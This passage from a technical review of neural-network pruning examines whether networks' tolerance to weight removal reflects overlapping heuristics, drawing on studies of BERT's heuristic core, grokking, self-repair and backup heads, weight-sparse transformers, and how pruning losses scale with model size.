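Because h varies between batches, the weight is multiplied by a different factor A = 1 − ηh at each step. If A is usually below 1 but occasionally above it, the weight normally shrinks, but a run of large factors can make it grow very quickly. Over time, the chance that the weight is larger than some large value t falls roughly as 1/t^a, where the exponent a satisfies

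average of |A|^a = 1

Suppose |A| is 0.8 or 1.1 with equal probability. The exponent is then about 5.7, so doubling t makes a weight of that size about 50 times rarer. If |A| is instead 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the exponent is 1 because the two values average 1, and doubling t only halves the probability. A large learning rate or a small batch makes A vary more, which makes the tail heavier.

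The effect on magnitude pruning can be large. The smallest 90% of weights account for about 56% of the sum of squared weights if the weights follow a bell curve, but only 19% if they follow a power law with an exponent of 2.2. When the exponent is below 2, this share shrinks toward zero as the number of weights grows.

Barsbey and colleagues proved that if the weights have heavy tails and behave almost independently of one another, as they can in very wide networks, the error from pruning becomes arbitrarily small as the network grows. In their experiments, a larger ratio of learning rate to batch size gave heavier tails and more compressible networks. These settings, like the penalties on weight size that Han and colleagues compared, would then affect how prunable a network is even when the task stays the same.

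Other evidence is mixed. The theorem implies that wider networks should be able to lose a larger share of their weights, but Schoots and colleagues found that the share barely changed with width. In their work on linear mode connectivity, Frankle and colleagues report the smallest subnetworks that matched dense networks trained at two learning rates. For VGG-16, the subnetwork needed 1.5% of the weights at a learning rate of 0.1 and 5.5% at 0.01, as heavy tails would predict. For ResNet-20, the order was reversed, with 16.8% at 0.1 and 8.6% at 0.01. However, the dense ResNet-20 was about 3 percentage points less accurate at the lower rate, so its subnetworks had a lower accuracy to match.

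## Testing whether the network contains overlapping heuristics

One argument that neural networks consist of overlapping heuristics starts from pruning. Researchers can delete most of a network's weights and the network still works. If it ran a single algorithm, every step would be necessary, so such deep cuts would break it. The network must therefore consist of many heuristics, enough of which survive the cuts to get most answers right.

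The claim about a single algorithm is wrong, because a network can contain many copies of one algorithm. Suppose the task is to multiply three numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. One neuron can compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Seven more neurons, each with a different set of inputs negated, detect the other seven combinations. The output layer adds the outputs of the neurons whose combination has a product of 1 and subtracts the rest, so eight neurons give the exact answer. A network with 1,000 neurons could contain 125 copies of this group and add up their outputs. Deleting any 124 copies would remove 99.2% of the neurons without changing the sign of any output.

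The 125 groups are separate subnetworks that each do the whole task, but because they are copies, they always give the same output. The argument requires evidence of several mechanisms that can each do the task but give different outputs on some unusual inputs.

### Pruning one network several times

One way to look for several mechanisms is to prune the same trained network repeatedly:

1. Train a network and freeze its weights, so that later steps cannot build a mechanism that wasn't there.
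2. Search for a mask that preserves the network's behavior on ordinary data. Repeat the search with different random seeds at the same sparsity.
3. Count the parts that the resulting subnetworks share, and compare the count with what chance would give.
4. Test each subnetwork on inputs for which the candidate heuristics give different answers.

| Parts the subnetworks share | Behavior on unusual inputs | What this suggests |
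|---|---|---|
| Few | Similar | Copies of one mechanism |
| Few | Different | Separate heuristics |
| Many | Similar | One mechanism surrounded by idle weights |
| Many | Different | A shared base with different additions |

The overlap expected by chance depends on the sparsity. Two random masks that each keep half of a network's heads will share about a quarter of all the heads, and two that each keep more than half must overlap. But if twelve random masks each keep 30% of 144 heads, the expected number of heads kept by all twelve is 144 × 0.3¹², or less than one in ten thousand. Even one head kept by all twelve would therefore be strong evidence that it matters.

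### The heuristic core

Bhaskar and colleagues ran this test on BERT after training it further on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that the second sentence follows if it shares many words with the first. The HANS dataset contains pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran". In the HANS tests below, the second sentence never follows from the first, so a model that only looked for shared words would score close to zero.

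They learned on/off switches for the attention heads, as in the memorization experiments, and for the feed-forward layers (the neurons between attention layers). They trained the switches to reach a target sparsity while keeping the pruned model's predictions on MNLI close to the full model's. They ran the search with 12 random seeds, and it never removed a feed-forward layer, so the subnetworks differ only in their heads.

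At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks were within 3% of the full model's accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs with "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. Different subnetworks handled different kinds of exception. One scored 50.2% on the "if" pairs and 19.5% on pairs that swap the subject and object, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%. At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks got 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on nearly every HANS test.

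The same nine heads appeared in all the subnetworks, including those that failed on HANS, which suggests that the heuristics are not entirely separate. Bhaskar and colleagues called these heads the heuristic core. They found the same nine when they pruned a copy of the model saved during training, just before its HANS scores began to rise. Four of the nine are the heads mentioned earlier that link words occurring in both sentences, and some of the others attend mostly to the marker between the sentences.

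They then deleted only core heads from the full model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with HANS tests in the last four columns.

| Heads deleted | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Misleading preposition | Clause with "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
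| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| All three core heads | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Deleting three of the heads behind the shared-words rule cut accuracy on the swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%. If the model had a separate mechanism for the exceptions, deleting those heads should have left the HANS scores alone or even raised them. The heads that handle exceptions evidently need the output of the heads that find shared words. This makes sense, since a model can't detect that "doctor" and "president" have changed places without first matching up the two words. The heuristics are therefore layered, with later ones correcting earlier ones, and can't replace one another.

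However, there is some sign of overlap in the simplest rule. Without the three heads, the model still scored 80.4% on MNLI, and its near-zero score on swapped sentences is what the shared-words rule would produce. Other parts of the model could apparently still apply something like that rule, but none could replace the correction the heads had provided.

Bhaskar and colleagues also stress that deleting the three heads together did more damage on swapped sentences than the separate deletions combined, with a drop of 83.1 points compared with 75.8. The reverse was true on the "if" sentences, where the joint drop was 12.9 points and the separate drops added up to 21.1, so some of what those heads contribute there seems to overlap.

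How the model's effective size changed during training is further evidence of layering. Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given test is within 3 points of the full model's. It stayed about the same for MNLI but rose steeply for HANS as the model learned the exceptions by adding heads to the core.

The results were similar for QQP, a dataset of question pairs, some of which have the same meaning. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were also in the MNLI core. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and GPT-2 gave similar results, though GPT-2 also had some new behavior that the researchers could not explain. They tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and they warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may learn to generalize differently. The study is good evidence of layered heuristics in small models, but it doesn't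 show whether large language models are organized similarly.

### Competing subnetworks

Bhaskar and colleagues had expected they might find separate subnetworks competing during training, because such competition explains grokking. In grokking, a network first learns its training examples but does little better than chance on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps to 100%.

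*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking on the multiplication task described above. Each example was a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and had to learn those positions from 1,000 examples. At many points during training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the fewest neurons that gave the same predictions as the whole network.

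Before the jump in accuracy, the network needed a large number of neurons. At the jump, that number fell by orders of magnitude, and five finished networks needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The neurons it still needed had weights of ordinary size until shortly before the jump. Their weights then grew rapidly, while a penalty on large weights shrank those in the rest of the network. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that generalizes perfectly.

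They suggest that the finished networks use the eight-neuron method or a six-neuron variant of it. They inferred this from the number of neurons and did not check what each neuron computed. A four-neuron method also exists, but training never found it. If they are right, more than 99% of the neurons in these networks can be removed, and the networks run a single exact algorithm. The network was much less prunable earlier in training, when two mechanisms were competing. Inferring overlapping heuristics from prunability would therefore have picked out the wrong stage of training.

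BERT's subnetworks share their most important heads, whereas the two in the toy network are largely separate. BERT's effective size also grew as it generalized, whereas the toy network's shrank. A network with either kind of organization could therefore have high or low prunability. Competition may also arise more easily on a toy task with an exact solution, because a network that has found the exact solution no longer needs approximate ones.

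### Tickets throughout BERT

An earlier study of BERT seems to show that nearly any part of the model can perform the language tasks it is trained on. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) trained BERT further on nine language tasks and removed attention heads and feed-forward layers for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They called what remained the "good" subnetwork. They also built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the parts they had removed. Because the good subnetwork usually held more than half of the model, they had to add randomly chosen parts to the bad one to match its size. They then reset each subnetwork to BERT's pretrained weights and trained it alone, much as in a lottery-ticket experiment.

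The retrained good subnetworks performed nearly as well as the full model, and random subnetworks of the same size mostly matched the good ones. Even the bad subnetworks had an average task score of 0.67 out of 1, close to the 0.68 of a strong pre-BERT system. A subnetwork of the same size that started from new random weights averaged only 0.52, so the bad subnetworks benefited from BERT's original training.

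These results do not show that BERT had several mechanisms for each task, because the subnetworks were retrained after pruning. Their pretrained weights may only have been a useful starting point for learning a new mechanism. The good and bad subnetworks also shared some parts. Removing individual weights separated the two groups more clearly, with the bad subnetworks averaging 0.51.

Prasanna and colleagues found little agreement across five seeds about which heads survived. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32. Most heads had similarly low importance scores at any point in the pruning, so small differences decided which ones were removed first. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later study by Bhaskar and colleagues, in which every subnetwork shared nine heads, because the seeds varied different things. Prasanna and colleagues'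 seeds changed the starting weights of the output layer before BERT trained on the task, so they compared five different trained models. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned one trained model repeatedly, and only this method tests whether several mechanisms exist side by side in a single network.

### Self-repair

A network may also tolerate a deletion because its other parts compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, so that the layer no longer helped with the answer. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer, which partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Self-repair is any such compensation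 within the same forward pass, with no change to the weights.

The model was trained without dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step and can make the network better at working when parts are missing. The model's ability to compensate must therefore have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Each head adds its output to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much that output alone raises the correct token's logit, which is the head's direct effect. If a researcher removes the head and no later part of the network responds, the logit should fall by the direct effect. Self-repair is the expected fall minus the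 actual fall. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

#### Compensation without a backup

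Self-repair can occur even if no other component does the missing head's job. Part of it comes from normalization, a step that divides the final running total by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the one after, the correct token's logit changes by

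(S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so self-repair is 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

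Weaker suppression also contributes to measured self-repair. Some neurons and heads reduce the score that earlier components have given to a token. If one component adds x to the correct logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the earlier component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The calculation counts the difference as 0.7x of self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the lost function.

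*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in GPT-2 XL. The tests used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. When the ten most important copying heads were deleted, the rest of the network compensated by 0.97 logits. About 0.51 came from other components that contributed more to the right answer, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and most of the rest from normalization. So roughly half of the compensation came from components that might count as backups. Larger models compensated less in these tests.

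#### Backup heads

Duplicated weights and self-repair both make a network look prunable. A duplicated weight contributes the same amount whether or not its duplicate is present, whereas in self-repair the remaining parts change their outputs after a deletion because their inputs have changed. A backup attention head may do little while the main head is present, so an ordinary forward pass doesn't show that it could do more.

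Backup heads are the best candidates in a large model for several mechanisms that can each do the same job. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads may be able to do the same task, with the earliest one usually doing it and signalling that it is done. In support, they found that backup heads copied names when given the main heads' usual input, and that some heads do less when their own output is added to their input. However, heads that attend to the previous word did not seem to have backups, and later layers could not easily repeat some of the model's complex circuits.

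A backup head may perform the same operation as the main head. A second head that copies "Mary" in the same way makes the network redundant but does not add a new heuristic. To test whether the two heads use different heuristics, researchers would need sentences on which the heads copy different names.

Self-repair can also make a main head and its backup each look expendable, like the two interacting weights in the Optimal Brain Surgeon example, even though the network would fail if both were removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this compensation could partly explain Michel's finding that many of BERT's heads can be removed.

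### Transformers trained with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a network with few spare weights and then see how it does a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest entries in each table of weights to zero after every training step. The share they kept fell from 100% over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

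Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (such as neurons, or single channels of an attention head) that still performed well with all other nodes fixed at their average output. At the same loss on these tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in a dense model of similar overall ability. Deleting only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

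The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit does not combine several partial rules to produce the answer.

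However, a small circuit can still be a rule of thumb, so having few removable weights doesn't guarantee that a network has learned an exact algorithm. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, one of the models detects open brackets and averages the result over the preceding text. It treats the list as nested if the average is high. In a very long list the average falls, and the model wrongly closes a nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the whole model. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar rule.

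#### What sparse circuits show about dense models

Circuits in dense models might be larger because they contain several mechanisms, but there are other explanations. A dense model may spread each concept across many neurons that also represent other concepts, so one mechanism takes up many nodes. Its extra connections may also do nothing useful. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, describes "interference weights", which connect model components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. They can arise because a model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions. Pruning them would not harm the model, and they are unrelated to overlapping heuristics.

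Sparse training also changes what a network learns. Gao and colleagues note that it discourages a model from using more neurons than it needs to represent a concept. If a dense model had two overlapping mechanisms for closing strings, sparse training might well have left only one. Some duplication still remained, and in a few places the researchers had to merge apparently redundant parts by hand to get a clean circuit.

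Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity between them. They changed the channel in the sparse model that records the kind of quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. This is some evidence that the dense model represents the same information, but it does not show that the dense model uses only that one mechanism.

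*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial share of individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in language models can be described about as compactly with ordinary neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Dense models may therefore be less tangled than they appear from their weights.

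Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also chose simple tasks. Finding a single circuit for closing quotation marks does not show how a large model handles tasks with many exceptions, where we would most expect several heuristics.

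### Circuits that pruning creates

All the searches above assume that the full network uses the subnetwork found by pruning. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. Drori replicated the main result of Gao and colleagues with small models trained on simple stories, then pruned a model to do a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the pruned model had to say "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". No model would learn the nonsense rule from stories, so pruning must have created the mechanism by choosing what to delete.

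His experiment most relevant to the seed test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first name. He pruned one model with 100 different seeds, using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules fit these sentences. The correct rule uses the gender of the first name, and the wrong one uses the opposite of the second name's gender. Of the 77 subnetworks that did well, many followed only the wrong rule and gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must mostly have used the correct rule.

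A researcher who saw only the subnetworks might conclude that the model contained two heuristics. The wrong rule may have had some influence in the full model, but pruning could also have created it, as it created the nonsense rule. Normalization makes it easier for pruning to create a rule, because it amplifies the remaining nodes when most of the activity is gone. When Drori kept the normalization at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger, but in one of two models they generalized worse. A commenter on the post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete, and the circuit has to work whatever the choice.

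The differences between the 12 BERT subnetworks are open to the same objection. Bhaskar and colleagues chose the masks using only MNLI, so the search did little to preserve heads that matter mainly for HANS, and which of those heads remained may have been due to chance. One subnetwork scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences, above the full model's 33.0%, so it was not simply a working part of that model.

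The evidence for layering is stronger because it comes from deleting only three heads from the full model. Deleting several heads at once can disrupt a model in ways largely unrelated to their normal role. But accuracy fell by only 2.9 points on MNLI and by 83.1 points on the swapped sentences, so general disruption can't explain much of the larger drop.

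## Comparing small and large models

If a network gains spare weights as it grows, pruning the same share of weights should harm a larger model less. Frantar and Alistarh reported this pattern in 2023 for the OPT language models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They pruned each model to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, without retraining. The table gives the extra loss on WikiText-2 in nats, calculated from their perplexities, for SparseGPT and magnitude pruning.

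| OPT model | Dense perplexity | Extra loss, SparseGPT | Extra loss, magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 0.08 | 3.1 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 0.00 | 6.1 |
| 175B | 8.35 | −0.02 | 8.5 |

With SparseGPT, the extra loss from pruning falls from about 0.3 nats to nothing as models get larger, with exceptions at 350 million and 13 billion parameters. It also falls under a stricter rule that every group of four neighbouring weights must contain two zeros, from 0.32 nats at 2.7 billion parameters to 0.05 at 175 billion. The slight improvement in the largest model after pruning seems to be specific to this text.

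Magnitude pruning gives nearly the opposite result, with larger models generally doing worse. OPT-175B could lose only about 10% of its weights this way before its perplexity rose significantly, compared with 60% under SparseGPT. This is probably because magnitude pruning ignores the few very large features that Sun and colleagues found in large language models. Larger models thus seem to have more weights they can spare, but a method that ignores the inputs is also more likely to delete the wrong ones in a larger model.

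Frantar and Alistarh speculated that larger models are easier to prune because they have more parameters than they need, and left the question to later work. Their experiment stopped at moderate sparsity for most model sizes and didn't include retraining, so it doesn't show whether larger models are still easier to prune at much higher sparsity.

### Image and text-embedding models

The clearest recent support comes from image models. Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026), in *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, removed whole neurons and attention heads from 27 transformers without changing the surviving weights. They gave each neuron and head an importance score, then adjusted the scores by gradient descent so that the model would work as well as possible at 14 sparsities, from 5% to 70% of its arithmetic operations removed. The scores give a single ranking, so one can delete as many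 of the lowest-ranked neurons and heads as needed.

At 50% sparsity, the smallest model in the DeiT-III family lost 33.2 points of ImageNet accuracy and the largest lost 5.3. In the DINOv3 family, a medium-sized model lost 26.1 points and a larger one lost 1.8. Accuracy was measured by giving each image the label of the most similar images in a labelled set.

Larger text models did not consistently tolerate pruning better than smaller ones. Simoncini and colleagues pruned models that turn a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison, and scored them on a suite of 41 tasks. With 60% of their weights removed, the Qwen3 embedding models lost 18.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 19.5 at 4 billion and 15.7 at 8 billion, which the researchers describe as no consistent trend. In the BGE family, the loss shrank only from 10.0 points in the smallest model to 8.7 in the largest. The type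 of model mattered more than its size. E5-L, which reads text in both directions, lost 5.1 points at the same sparsity.

The pruning method also affects these comparisons. At 60% sparsity, the larger DINOv3 model kept 79.4% accuracy with the learned ranking and less than 20% with every earlier method tested. With only the earlier methods, this large model would have looked fragile.

### Language models at 90% sparsity and beyond

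Larger language models have little or no advantage at extreme sparsity. The next table uses results from BEST, Jang and colleagues' method of gradual pruning with retraining. The ratio is the pruned model's perplexity divided by the dense model's.

| Model | Ratio at 95% sparsity | Extra loss at 90% | Extra loss at 95% | Extra loss at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2.46 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
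| LLaMA-2-13B | 2.61 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.26 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.32 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.54 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.45 |

At 95% sparsity, the ratios lie between 2.26 and 2.61 and don't fall as models get larger. Only the two LLaMA-2 models and the two Qwen3 models allow a comparison within one family, and in both pairs the larger model did slightly worse. Qwen2.5-32B belongs to a different generation from the Qwen3 models, so its ratio is weak evidence about the effect of size.

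The LLaMA-2 models may differ at high sparsity partly because of their training settings. At 70% and 90% sparsity, Jang and colleagues retrained both models with the same learning rate, and the 13B model lost slightly less performance than the 7B model. At 95% and 99%, they used a learning rate five times lower for the 13B model, and it lost more. At 99%, its perplexity was 22.07, worse than the 7B model's 19.67, although it had about twice as many weights left. Since higher sparsity generally needs a higher learning rate, the 13B model was probably undertrained.

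#### ETAPS and models of up to 70 billion parameters

Retraining a model with 70 billion weights takes a great deal of memory, because a standard optimizer such as Adam stores two additional numbers for each weight it trains. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, reduced this requirement with a method called ETAPS:

1. Run some text through the model and record the average absolute slope of the loss for each weight.
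2. Score every weight by its magnitude times that average, and delete the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model until it reaches the sparsity scheduled for this stage.
3. Keep the surviving weights frozen except for a small set, chosen mainly because the loss is most sensitive to them, and train only changes to that set.
4. Use the slopes recorded during this training to score the weights for the next stage.

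For high sparsities, ETAPS uses 32 stages. The first has 8 training steps and the last has 248, since the model needs more time to adjust when few weights remain. As with BEST, the gradual schedule matters most at high sparsity. On LLaMA-2-7B, deleting all the weights at once and then training gave nearly the same perplexity as ETAPS at 50% sparsity, but at 90% it gave 34.17, compared with 20.98 for ETAPS. With no training between deletions, the perplexity at 90% was 463.

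Randrianantenaina and colleagues retrained every model on about 67 million tokens of C4 web text. The table shows their results at 90% sparsity. The second column is the size of the trained set as a share of the prunable weights.

| Model | Share trained | Ratio, WikiText-2 | Extra loss, WikiText-2 | Extra loss, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 6.3% | 2.89 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2.3% | 3.74 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
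| Gemma-2-2B | 2.1% | 3.99 | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.9% | 2.97 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.2% | 3.84 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1.0% | 3.59 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.6% | 3.52 | 1.26 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.7% | 1.83 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Within the LLaMA-2 and Gemma families, the larger models lost less. For LLaMA-2, the difference between the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters was only 0.08 nats on WikiText-2, but 0.22 on C4. In the OPT family, the larger model lost more. Differences between families can be much greater than differences between sizes. LLaMA-2-70B and DeepSeek-67B have almost the same number of weights, but LLaMA-2-70B lost twice as much on both texts. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may not be reliable.

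The OPT results also show that a larger model's advantage can reverse at high sparsity. With ETAPS, the extra loss on WikiText-2 was 0.11 nats for OPT-125M and 0.02 for OPT-1.3B at 50% sparsity, 0.44 and 0.33 at 70%, and 0.76 and 0.70 at 80%. At 90%, the larger model's extra loss was higher, at 1.32 nats against 1.06. ELSA, the method of Lee and colleagues, gives the same reversal on LLaMA-2. The extra loss was 0.83 nats for the 13B model and 0.88 for the 7B model at 70% sparsity, but 1.82 and 1.60 at 90%.

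The 2023 finding still holds fairly well at moderate sparsity if the weights to remove are chosen carefully. At 90% sparsity and above, whether the larger model loses more or less performance depends on the model family and the retraining procedure.

#### How much the length of retraining matters

The amount of retraining affects these results more than model size does. When Jang and colleagues ran BEST on LLaMA-2-7B with 67 million tokens of C4 instead of 524 million of SlimPajama, the loss on WikiText-2 was higher by 0.51 nats at 70% sparsity, 0.49 at 90%, 0.59 at 95% and 0.74 at 99%. Part of this increase may come from the different retraining text, but the increase at 90% is 16 times the difference between the 7B and 13B models.

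A fixed number of tokens also gives a larger model less retraining for its size. ETAPS used about one token for every 100 prunable weights in LLaMA-2-7B and one for every 1,000 in LLaMA-2-70B. This probably makes the large models look less prunable than they are. The share of weights that are trained also shrinks as models grow, but this seems to matter less, at least for LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues trained only a quarter as many weights, the model's perplexity stayed about the same on WikiText-2, at 20.70, and rose from 17.39 to 18.80 on C4.

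A large model pruned with only short retraining can also perform worse than its remaining weights allow. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-70B has about 6.8 billion prunable weights left, slightly more than the dense LLaMA-2-7B, yet its perplexity is 11.69 and the dense 7B model's is 5.47. This gap may also come mostly from short retraining, so it doesn't prove that the large model needed most of its weights. On OPT-1.3B, ETAPS reached a perplexity of 54.64 at 90% sparsity, while BEST, which normally retrains on eight times as many tokens, reached 25.23 at 90.5%. The dense OPT-125M, which has a similar number of weights, has a perplexity of 27.60, so the pruned model did much worse than the small one with ETAPS and slightly better with BEST.

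### Repair after equal damage

Gupta and colleagues instead damaged heads that a task depends on and measured how much of the damage the rest of the network made up for. They tested six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same sentences about Mary and John that were used for GPT-2 XL. Their measure was the margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

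Their accounting is

harm = deficit − repair

The deficit is the direct effect that the damaged heads lose, the harm is the measured fall in the margin, and the repair is the part of the deficit that the rest of the network makes up for. The deficit equals the harm plus the repair by definition, so the useful findings are the size of each term and the source of the repair. As in GPT-2 XL, repair has three parts. These are weaker suppression by later heads (the release of suppression), normalization, and the backup response, which is the net change in all the other heads and the feed-forward layers.

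The ten most important copying heads contribute different amounts in different models, so deleting ten heads from each would not do equal damage. Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same deficit before repair, 0.5 logits, by interpolating between deletions of different numbers of heads. In the 410M model, repair restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the margin slightly above its original value. In the 12B model, a deficit of about 0.38 logits remained after repair.

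They checked this with a larger deficit. They chose the heads and the strength of the damage on 1,000 sentences, then applied both unchanged to 2,000 new sentences. The values are in logits.

| Pythia model | Deficit | Release of suppression | Backup response | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
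| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered completely, while in the three larger ones 54–68% of the deficit remained as harm. This looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. If size had no effect, the three smallest models would have the three lowest harms by chance one time in twenty, so these six models are only modest evidence of a general trend. The small models also recovered in different ways. Most of the repair in the 410M model came from weaker suppression, which isn't a backup, while the 1B model relied on the backup response.

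#### Why the larger models repaired less

The larger models had less suppression to release. In the undamaged 410M model, the suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. To see why, Gupta and colleagues estimated what each model would predict if it stopped after each layer. In the four smaller models, the average margin rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the end. The researchers suggest that small models overshoot and then correct themselves, while large models form the answer more precisely and need less correction. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training, which broadly fits this idea. But the overshoot vanished when the researchers compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of the other name, so the explanation is tentative.

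Larger models still had backup heads. When the researchers forced the responding heads in the 12B model to keep their original output, harm rose by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. A single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, while 34 heads together supplied that share in the 12B model. A response spread over many heads might include changes that cancel one another, but the researchers did not test this.

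#### How far the result extends

The harm, a drop of 0.38 logits, is small compared with the 12B model's average margin of 4.32 logits. That margin makes "Mary" about 75 times as probable as "John". The drop lowers this ratio to about 51, so the model would still nearly always choose the right name.

The study also targeted its damage at one task, which ordinary pruning doesn't do. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues deleted half of all eligible heads at random. Repair was around zero on average and showed no clear trend with model size. A trend appeared only with "unlucky" masks that covered many of the most important copying heads, found by searching up to 200,000 random masks for the three worst. None of the masks could delete the suppressing heads, although a real pruning method might.

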